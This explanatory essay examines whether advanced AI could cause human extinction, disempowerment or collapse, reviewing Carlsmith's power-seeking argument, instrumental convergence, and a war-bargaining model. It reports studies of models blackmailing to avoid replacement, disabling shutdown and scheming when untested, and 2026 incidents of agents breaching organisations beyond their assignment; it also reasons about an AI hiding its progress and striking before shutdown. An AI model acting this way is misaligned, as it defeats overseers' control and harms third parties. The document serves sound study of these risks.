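# Could advanced AI displace humanity, and would a global catastrophe make it more likely?

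## What is claimed: extinction, loss of control and collapse

Some researchers argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently end human control of the world. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most tasks and can pursue long tasks on its own. In an AI takeover, such systems gain control over the world's main decisions and resources against human wishes, whether or not people die. Displacement is a broader term that covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of human influence, if caused by AI, with or without a takeover. It is also unclear whether a global catastrophe with another cause, such as a nuclear war, would make displacement more likely. A war could weaken the institutions that keep AI in check, but it could also destroy the factories needed to make AI.

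People in the field often state their fears as a "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability that AI causes some kind of doomsday. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an Axios explainer from September 2026, pointed out that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two people who both say "10 percent" may therefore mean different outcomes, which hinders debate. The same article cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The fear of losing control is thus about future systems, although Axios also mentioned recent cases in which AI agents acted harmfully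 on their own.

### Three outcomes

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, permanent human disempowerment and irreversible civilisational collapse. Extinction, the simplest to define, means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed seven billion people would not meet this definition, and neither would one that left a few thousand survivors unable to have children, because the fate of the species would then depend on biology and on whatever medicine the survivors still had.

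Disempowerment means that people lose effective influence over their collective future. It is permanent if they have no realistic way to regain that influence. For Sienicki and Sienicki, people have influence if they can in practice shape the aims that AI systems serve, challenge the systems' decisions and revise the arrangements that govern them. This does not require people to supervise every action of every machine.

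Civilisational collapse is a large, lasting loss of the industry, institutions and knowledge that sustain global civilisation, with many people still alive. It is irreversible if the survivors and their descendants can never regain enough of these to have a viable future, even one unlike the present. A long collapse is not necessarily irreversible, because a dark age of several centuries could still end.

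None of these outcomes has to arrive by way of another. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, imagined a superintelligence (an AI far beyond any human mind) that someone asks to solve a mathematical problem, and that turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Governments and factories could be in perfect order until the day it happened. For collapse without extinction, the philosopher Toby Ord gave an example in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books: a large catastrophe brings down civilisation and ruins the environment, so that humanity's potential is gone although people live on. If no AI survives either, these people are poor but nobody rules them. Disempowerment can occur with neither extinction nor collapse, in a world where machines make all the important decisions and keep a large human population healthy and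 well fed. (Extinction does, trivially, leave no human institutions and no human influence. The three come apart only for people who are still alive.)

Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how the harm would reach everyone, even though people are widely dispersed and some depend far less than others on modern infrastructure. Anyone who predicts irreversible collapse has to explain why the survivors would never reorganise and rebuild, and anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why every way of regaining control over decisions would fail.

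The distinctions also matter for arithmetic. Let $C$ be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI causes, and let $Q$ be the probability that humanity, given $C$, avoids all three outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki then split the total as follows:

$$P(\text{any of the three}) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(\text{any of the three, without } C)$$

They supply no numbers. For illustration, if $P(C)$ were 10 percent and $Q$ were 80 percent, the catastrophe branch would contribute 2 percentage points. The last term covers outcomes without a disaster, such as gradual disempowerment, and leaving it out means assuming it is zero. $Q$ also cannot be calculated by multiplying the chances of avoiding each outcome. If each of those chances were 90 percent, the product would be about 73 percent, but $Q$ could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent, depending on how far the same chains of events lead to all three outcomes.

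### Existential catastrophe

This literature usually uses the term existential catastrophe for an event that permanently destroys or drastically curtails humanity's long-term potential. The term derives from Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that, if it went badly, would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or do severe and lasting damage to what that life could become. He sorted such outcomes into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (human life continues but never develops much further), shrieks (an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a small part of what is desirable) and whimpers (an advanced civilisation gradually loses what people value). He listed badly programmed superintelligence as a bang if it kills everyone and as a shriek if it takes over and carries out faulty goals. Ord's *The precipice* (2020) divides existential catastrophes more simply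 into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can escape.

Both schemes can include all three outcomes, but disempowerment fits less well than the others because a permanently powerless humanity might still live comfortably. Calling that an existential catastrophe means judging that a large part of humanity's potential lies in deciding its own future, and Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this judgement is partly moral.

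If AI replaced people and went on to flourish, the result might not count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's or Ord's definition, even with every human dead. Bostrom wrote of intelligent life that originates on Earth, which would arguably include an AI civilisation. Ord wrote of humanity, but *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as extending the word to any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. Sienicki and Sienicki class extinction as existential on the stated assumption that no such successor carries humanity's prospects forward. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys four broad approaches to the definition and warns that the arguments for one over another are often far from conclusive. "Displacement" is the safer word here because it describes what happens to people and leaves open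 the value of whatever comes after them.

### Hard cases

Suppose that ten thousand people survive a disaster but have no industry left. The species is not extinct, however poor its prospects. The number of survivors alone does not settle whether civilisation has collapsed irreversibly. Bostrom pointed out that modern society may have used up too much of the easily reached coal, oil and minerals for a primitive society to rebuild, but also that recovery would be easier if plenty of information survived. Neither a low estimated chance of recovery nor a failure to recover by a particular date would prove that the collapse was permanent. If AI systems caused the disaster and still run mines and power stations elsewhere, the survivors could rebuild only where those systems did not stop them, so they would be disempowered as well as destitute.

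Humanity could be disempowered without extinction or collapse. Suppose people are prosperous and still hold elections, but the results change nothing. They have kept their formal authority but lost the influence that used to come with it, and the loss is permanent if there is no realistic way to reverse it. If a handful of people steer the AI, however, the voters have lost their power to other humans. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), list takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from AI takeover. Bostrom had already described a small group imposing its values on the world by choosing the first superintelligence's goals. Such a regime could well be an existential catastrophe, but it would be a stretch to call it displacement by AI, since a very small number of people would still be in charge.

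The world government that employs people in every post but follows AI advice in everything is harder to classify. If officials take the advice because it is good, and could refuse it, replace the system or change its instructions whenever they liked, they are delegating, and Sienicki and Sienicki see nothing existential in delegation as such. If no official can judge the advice any longer, nobody remembers how to do the work without it, and any ministry that refused it would fail within weeks, then people have been disempowered, even though nobody seized power. An observer could not tell these two governments apart by reading their decisions, which would be identical. Refusing the advice occasionally, or running one department without the system for a month, would be more informative. A government could also drift from the first condition into the second without anyone being able to say when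 it happened.

### From Butler to Yudkowsky and Soares

The idea that machines could disempower people without violence is older than the electronic computer. In June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler observed that machines were developing far faster than animals and plants ever had, and concluded that people were creating their own successors. He thought humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably be better off for it. He expected machines to treat people well because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones until they could reproduce by themselves. His satirical remedy was to destroy every machine at once. If that was already impossible, he added, servitude had begun and people had acquiesced in it.

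Alan Turing, a mathematician who helped found computer science, discussed this idea in two radio talks in 1951. He expected thinking machines to outstrip human abilities soon and eventually to take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He also allowed that people might keep machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments. Scholars still disagree about how seriously he meant these remarks.

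His former colleague, the statistician I. J. Good, was more explicit about the stakes. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that handing science and technology over to machines might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Yet he also held that human survival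 depended on building one early. The writer Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be a tool of humankind than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed such remarks into a long argument that a superintelligence would be difficult to control and could take over the world to reach its goals, and it brought the worry to a much wider public. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title states its thesis. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews their argument. Engineers make a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers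 until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave in new conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training for success produces systems that act as if they want things, and that what they want may be as far from what the developers intended as a taste for ice cream is from anything evolution "aimed" at. They conclude that a superintelligence with strange aims would have little use for people and would easily defeat them.

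The thesis is about hypothetical systems that outthink any human and are built with something like current methods. Kraus considers it unproven because three things remain unknown: how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals (the alignment problem), whether an AI with the wrong goals would prevail, and how society will have changed before anyone builds such a system. MacAskill and Moorhouse object to the common assumption that the outcome depends entirely on alignment, with humanity permanently disempowered if it fails and all other problems solved if it succeeds.

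### The questions on which the case turns

The argument for displacement consists of several separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. For a takeover to end in extinction, an AI must seek control, get it, and leave no survivors. Permanent disempowerment requires less, since everyone could survive and AI could gain control peacefully. Sienicki and Sienicki treat misuse as a separate pathway from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend), because a person could deliberately use AI for mass killing even if the AI had no aims of its own. Most of the disagreement is about six questions.

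- Would an AI seek control? A misaligned AI might find power useful for almost anything it was trying to do, or its aims might be too narrow or too short-lived for that to matter.
- Could it win? Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, and that an AI bent on takeover could face billions of people and perhaps billions of other capable AI systems.
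- Could it run without people? Butler's machines could not. A self-sufficient AI could maintain and multiply itself, through the machines under its control, if every human died. An AI that still needed human technicians would have a reason to keep some of them alive.
- Would people survive? An AI could hold all the power that matters and still have no reason to kill everyone, or no means of reaching them all.
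- Could control pass without a fight? Governments and firms might hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they could no longer take any of them back.
- Does a prior catastrophe change any of these answers? A nuclear war or a collapse of societies might be a risk factor, something that raises the probability of existential catastrophe without necessarily being one itself. It might equally set AI back by decades. The effect could also differ from question to question, for instance if a ruined world were easier for an AI to overpower but much harder for it to run alone.

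## Why an advanced AI might try to take control

Much of the debate about whether AI would seek control refers to the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today (research, engineering, military strategy, hacking, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do if they gained power over people. This category differs slightly from advanced AI, since such a system might be poor at most other tasks.

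### The six premises and their product

| Premise | 2021 figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It will be much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
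| This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent, and would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that fit the general idea but not every premise. He warned against relying on the number. When he used low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, in a note that gives no new figures for the separate premises.

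Multiplying the probabilities of several premises may bias the estimate downward. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the premises list what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when one could equally list what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith was aware of a related problem, which is that people hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. He redid the calculation with only three premises (65, 35 and 20 percent) and again got about 5 percent, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

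### Feasibility and incentives

Events since Carlsmith wrote have made it much more likely that people could build such systems and would want to. Carlsmith left a 20 percent chance that the incentives would be weak, mainly because collections of narrow tools might do the work instead. AI companies have since invested heavily in systems that plan and act for themselves. In *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, OpenAI set a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Feasibility is less settled, because the definition requires a system to beat the best humans at something that matters. But in *Path to Astra*, also from September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and hacking is on Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power. Carlsmith's 35 percent chance that nobody could build such systems by 2070 now looks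 far too high.

Setting both of these premises to 100 percent and leaving the other four figures unchanged gives a product of 9.9 percent. But the other figures should probably change too. Carlsmith gave only 40 percent to the claim that alignment would be much harder, partly because he thought 50 years was a long time to make progress. Developers will have had far less time if the systems arrive in the 2020s. On the other hand, he was writing before language models became as good at following instructions as they are now.

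### How training could produce unintended goals

The alignment premise compares the difficulty of building two kinds of capable system. The first would not seek power against its developers' intentions in any situation it actually encounters. The second would seek power this way but looks good enough to release. Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to make a system safe in every physically possible situation. He was much less sure how difficult it would be for the situations a system will actually encounter, since developers can limit these and train hard against any power-seeking they observe.

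Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding certain behaviour rather than by writing in goals, and the behaviour they reward is usually a stand-in for what they want. Carlsmith describes an AI trained to complete a boat race, which earned points for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another AI, trained on human ratings to grasp objects, learned to hold its hand where it merely looked to the rater as if it were grasping something. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions an agent that had to minimise the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and did so by putting a bucket over its head.

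Even with a perfect reward, an AI could still learn an unintended goal, because several different goals can produce the same good performance. Suppose an AI learns to leave mazes, and every training maze has a green arrow at the exit. It may have learned to look for exits or to look for green arrows, and its training record would be the same in both cases. If a new maze had the arrow somewhere else, an AI that had learned to look for arrows would go to the arrow and stay there. In a similar case from experiments, an agent that learned to open chests with keys started to collect keys for their own sake, and in places with plenty of keys it ignored the chests. In an older simulation that Carlsmith describes, evolving creatures that could hide from predators in trees became so attached to the trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them.

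Power-seeking often produces useful results, which earn rewards. Developers could punish any power-seeking they see, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that this combination could reward systems for seeking power discreetly, or where nobody is watching closely.

These accidents show that an AI's goals can go wrong, but not that they would go wrong badly enough to threaten humanity. Thorstad observes that an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but this would hardly matter. To be a threat, an AI would have to care so little about human disempowerment that its other goals outweighed that concern. He points out that many of the striking examples involve very simple systems, and he thinks a model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes. When he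 asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Carlsmith had already answered a version of this argument in 2021. He wrote that advanced systems will probably have to understand what people want in order to be useful, so the difficult part is getting them to pursue it. A model's reply to a hypothetical question is good evidence of what it understands, but much weaker evidence of what it will do several hours into a task that is going badly. Still, Thorstad is right that no toy example comes near the degree of misalignment a takeover would require.

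### Would a misaligned AI seek power?

Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why even a modest fault in an AI's goals could give it a reason to seek power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

A case from Carlsmith makes the reasoning easier to follow. An AI runs the electrical grid for two towns but has come, through some fault in its training, to care only about town A during storms. This is harmful, but by itself it does not threaten humanity's future. Now add some numbers for illustration. Town A will have power 99 percent of the time if the AI stays in charge and 90 percent of the time if the operators replace it, and there is an even chance that they will. If the AI does nothing, it can expect 94.5 percent. If it tries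 to prevent the replacement, it succeeds with probability $s$, and failure makes replacement certain, so it can expect

$$99s + 90(1 - s) = 90 + 9s$$

This is more than 94.5 whenever $s$ is greater than one half. The result depends little on the AI's particular goal. An AI that cared only about town B, or about low fuel costs, would face a similar calculation with different numbers. None of these AIs would have to value survival or power for its own sake.

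Bostrom's list of goals that are useful in this way includes self-preservation, protection of one's existing goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Carlsmith finds a rudimentary example in OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek. The AI players earned rewards only for seeing or not being seen, but they learned to seize the movable blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock away ramps useful only to the seekers.

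But suppose the grid AI also dislikes defying its operators, and would give up five percentage points of electricity to avoid it. It will then leave them alone even if it is certain that resistance would succeed, because resisting is worth 99 minus 5, or 94, which is less than the 94.5 it expects from doing nothing. Thorstad's main objection works in the same way. Showing that power would help agents with many different goals does not show that they would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for a takeover requires the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

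The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes the same inference in *Instrumental divergence*. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that very few goals are convergent without substantial assumptions about what the agents want. He accepts that a superintelligent agent might tend to keep its options open. But disempowering people might close options off, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

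In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to express instrumental convergence mathematically. In a much simplified version of their reasoning, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. In three quarters of the possible ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, the agent can reach the best state only by staying on. The researchers proved a general result of this kind, and conjectured that agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else.

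Thorstad replies by adding a "Dreamland", a sealed-off region with many harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would now enter Dreamland and never leave, so if the method is sound, it also provides an easy way to make AI safe. If a clever agent would see through the trick, the method can't be trusted. He also notes that most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would have them robbing old ladies rather than helping them across the street. Decent people don't do this because their upbringing shaped their values, as training shapes an AI's. This seems correct, and it means that the dispute is about how well training works, which can't be settled by a theorem about shuffled rewards.

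Tarsney (2025) defends part of the claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He counts one position as more powerful than another if it lets an agent bring about a larger set of probability distributions over outcomes. When one position is clearly more powerful in this sense, an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose it as the alternative, and often more likely. But many positions cannot be ranked this way, and nobody can predict which of those an agent would choose without knowing something about its goals. For example, an agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants better odds of the few good ones.

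Near-absolute power is an exception. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty would be in an excellent position whatever it wanted, so Tarsney expects this prospect to tempt most agents that maximise expected value, unless they can already expect to do very well or the attempt is very costly. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts a good deal about an AI with a real chance of controlling everything, and rather little about one among many strong rivals. He also stresses that gaining power need not mean taking it from others. If several easygoing friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever anyone suggested, they all have complete power over the toppings. (People and a misaligned AI would presumably be less easygoing.)

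A defender of Carlsmith's argument can concede that most AI systems would not seek power most of the time, because the argument requires only that some of them do so in some situations. Carlsmith made a similar point about people before Thorstad or Gallow published their objections. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If AI systems sought power in only one task in a million, they would still do so about ten times in ten million tasks. This is a good reply to the claim that power-seeking would be rare, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's point about degree. An AI that sometimes exceeds its authority may still be very far from one that would disempower humanity.

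### Laboratory studies and the incidents of 2026

Researchers have looked for such dispositions in real systems. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study for Anthropic by Lynch and colleagues, placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. The models learned either that the company planned to replace them or that its plans conflicted with their assigned goal. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal. The scenarios were contrived, and the models may have noticed this. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in 6.5 percent of runs where it stated that it was in a test.

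Other experiments have tested whether models resist being shut down. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study from Palisade Research, found that some models disabled a shutdown procedure to finish a simple task. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, suspected that the models were merely confused about which instruction mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they reported that the resistance disappeared once they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task. But Palisade's researchers later found that some newer models sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to.

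An AI is scheming when it hides what it is doing to pursue a goal of its own. Scheming is hard to study because a scheming AI would try to behave well when observed. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models against covert behaviour, such as withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but the models also became more likely to realise they were being tested, which may account for part of the improvement.

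In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did damage outside the laboratory when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

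At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* described simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute. An early version of GPT-6 Astra, without OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

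It is unclear whether this is power-seeking or overzealous task completion. An overzealous worker breaks a rule to finish a job and then stops, whereas a power-seeker also wants access that will be useful for other things later. METR's finding looks more like overzealousness, because an interest in how a test works is narrow and would probably not outlast the test. The Google DeepMind experiments also suggest that at least some apparent self-preservation was only misplaced diligence.

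But the two explanations overlap. The grid AI resisted replacement only for the sake of its task. Agents that break into a company's systems to find out how a test works are gaining access as a means to an end, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The Hugging Face incident also weakens Thorstad's appeal to the moral understanding of language models. These agents could very likely have explained why it is wrong to break into a stranger's computers, yet about 700 of them took part. The evidence so far supports the claim that capable systems will sometimes exceed their authority when this helps with a task, but it does not show that any of them wanted lasting control over people.

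The damage was also far below the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. He expected a good number of "warning shots" before any failure on that scale, and his 35 percent chance of avoiding one rested partly on the hope that people would respond to them. OpenAI responded by pausing training. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

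### From conflicting goals to open conflict

An AI might want more control than people will allow it and still never fight for it. Countries often have conflicting aims, but most of their disputes do not end in war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why rational leaders go to war even though it destroys things both sides want. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's theory to AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, that can reason strategically, and that have roughly human-level power.

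Suppose an AI and humanity dispute resources worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins the resources with probability $p$, and the war destroys a share $d$ of them. The AI can therefore expect $p(1-d)$ from war, and humanity $(1-p)(1-d)$. These add up to $1-d$, so both sides can always do better than fighting by dividing the $d$ that war would destroy. With even odds and a war that destroys a fifth of the resources, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, and both should prefer any deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6.

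Bargaining can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks its own chance is 70 percent, each expects 0.56 from war and will accept no less. Together they demand 1.12, but there is only 1 to share. No deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than $1/(1-d)$, which is 125 percent in this example. The sides cannot settle the disagreement just by sharing their estimates, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Goldstein expects the problem to be unusually bad between AI and people. Nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of military victory, the two sides have no earlier wars to learn from, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may not see it as something they can bargain with.

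A second obstacle would remain even if both sides knew everything. Suppose that an AI expects to be far stronger next year. That is a reasonable expectation, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that the best models were improving as if their training compute grew more than thirtyfold a year, although this does not translate directly into better odds in a war. Suppose also that there is a pot worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and that the winner of a war this year takes both. War still destroys a fifth of what the sides are fighting over. The AI's chance of winning is 10 percent now and will be 90 percent next year.

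If humanity fights now, it can expect $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 2 = 1.44$. If it waits, it can get at most the whole pot this year and 0.28 next year, because by then the AI could expect 0.72 from war and would accept no less. The total is 1.28, so humanity does better by fighting now, even if the AI offers all it can credibly offer.

Both sides would prefer to war a deal in which humanity takes the whole pot this year and half of it next year, for a total of 1.5. The AI would get 0.5, which is much better than the 0.16 it can expect from a war today. But next year the AI could expect 0.72 from a war and would have no reason to settle for 0.5. Humanity can foresee this, so it can't rely on the AI's promise to accept half. Fearon called this a commitment problem. One of Goldstein's historical examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming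 a stronger enemy later.

An AI that is still improving would do best to wait before trying to take control. It therefore has a reason to cooperate for now and to hide how quickly it is improving, so its good behaviour this year is poor evidence of what it will do next year. But if it believes that people are about to shut it down, it has little to gain by waiting and may act first. The same is true if its developer is about to replace it with a stronger system that has other goals. Because its power is about to decline, it might try to take control even if it would probably fail.

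People can influence how fast their rival grows, which a declining country usually can't. Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 30 percent next year, humanity could get as much as 1.76 by waiting, and a peaceful deal would be possible again. He cites later work by Fearon, which found that bargaining can still prevent war when power shifts gradually. But a misaligned AI would have reason to resist a cap or an off-switch, because accepting either would weaken it in every later negotiation. Goldstein also suggests letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they would have more to lose from a war.

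Once a war had started, it might be difficult to contain. Goldstein describes a game in which each side receives 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it receives nothing and its opponent receives 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if a side thinks its opponent is more likely than not to show restraint too. Human enemies have sometimes limited their wars by relying on obvious dividing lines, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. A war with an AI may lack such lines, because the AI may have no civilians or territory and its data centres may be in human cities.

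All of this treats AI as a single party that can make decisions. Goldstein thinks that loosely coordinated systems could still fight something like a civil war, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did work together without anyone organising them. A more serious limitation is that the theory is little help once one side is vastly stronger. If an AI had a 99 percent chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1 percent of what was at stake, both sides would still prefer some deals to fighting, but even the best of those deals for humanity would leave it with less than 2 percent.

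## Whether AI systems could overpower human society

People would gain little by bargaining with an AI vastly stronger than they are, so it matters whether any AI could become that strong. People who think one could become that strong give two arguments. The first is that a single system could be so much cleverer than people that it would find ways to win that they never considered. The second is that systems no cleverer than skilled professionals could overpower people by working together in enormous numbers.

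### Winning by cleverness

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. He argued that whether the first superintelligence would have one depends on how fast it improves. In past races to develop important technologies, the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. If an AI took decades to get from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, several rivals would be at a similar stage throughout. If it took days or weeks, it could finish before the runner-up had started, then use its superior hacking, persuasion, research and planning to stop anyone from catching up.

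AI research has sped up. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. Human researchers still control the development process, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

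Suppose a leading company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and starts progressing twice as fast. Measured in months of the rival's progress, its lead grows by one month every month and reaches 18 months after a year. That is a big commercial advantage, but it falls far short of world domination. The lead may not grow this way if the rival's researchers have similar AI tools.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can describe in advance how a superintelligence would win, just as the cavalry officers in their comparison could not have described modern weapons. A common analogy is chess, where someone playing a far stronger opponent can be confident of losing without being able to predict the moves. This is a fair answer to people who demand a detailed plan, but it also makes the argument hard to test. However, chess players start with equal forces and can see the whole board. A chess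 program that starts without its queen will usually lose to a grandmaster, even if it plays better moves. An AI that starts with no money, territory or weapons of its own has a similar handicap.

Cleverness also can't overcome some limits on prediction. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times as precisely adds less than a week to the useful forecast. Wars and financial markets may be unpredictable in a similar way. One reply is that controlling a system requires much less foresight than predicting it. Fusion researchers can hold turbulent plasma in place by correcting its movements very quickly, without knowing what it would do a minute later, but only because they already control the magnets.

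### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could overpower humanity without being superintelligent. He asked only whether they could win if they turned against people, not why they would. He compared them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find such a population alarming even if none of its members were a genius.

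His calculation used figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI might need. He assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take $10^{14}$ operations per second. The computing power for a single training run would therefore be enough to run one copy for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 317\ \text{million years}$$

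or roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky regarded this as only a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware. He also assumed that someone would pay for all this computing a second time, which seems likely once an expensive gamble on training has paid off.

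Current prices give a rough estimate of how many agents researchers could run at once. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That is about $11 an hour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. At $11 an hour, $2,400 a day would pay for about nine agents working around the clock, and $23,000 would pay for almost 90. A thousand researchers at the median rate would have about 9,000 agents running at once.

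Karnofsky's calculation can be repeated in dollars by assuming that a developer spends $1 billion at list prices and runs every agent nonstop for a year, at the same hourly rate as in AISI's test.

| | Karnofsky, for about 2036 | At late 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Resources used | One training run ($10^{30}$ operations) | $1 billion (chosen for illustration) |
| Cost of one agent | $10^{14}$ operations per second | About $96,000 a year |
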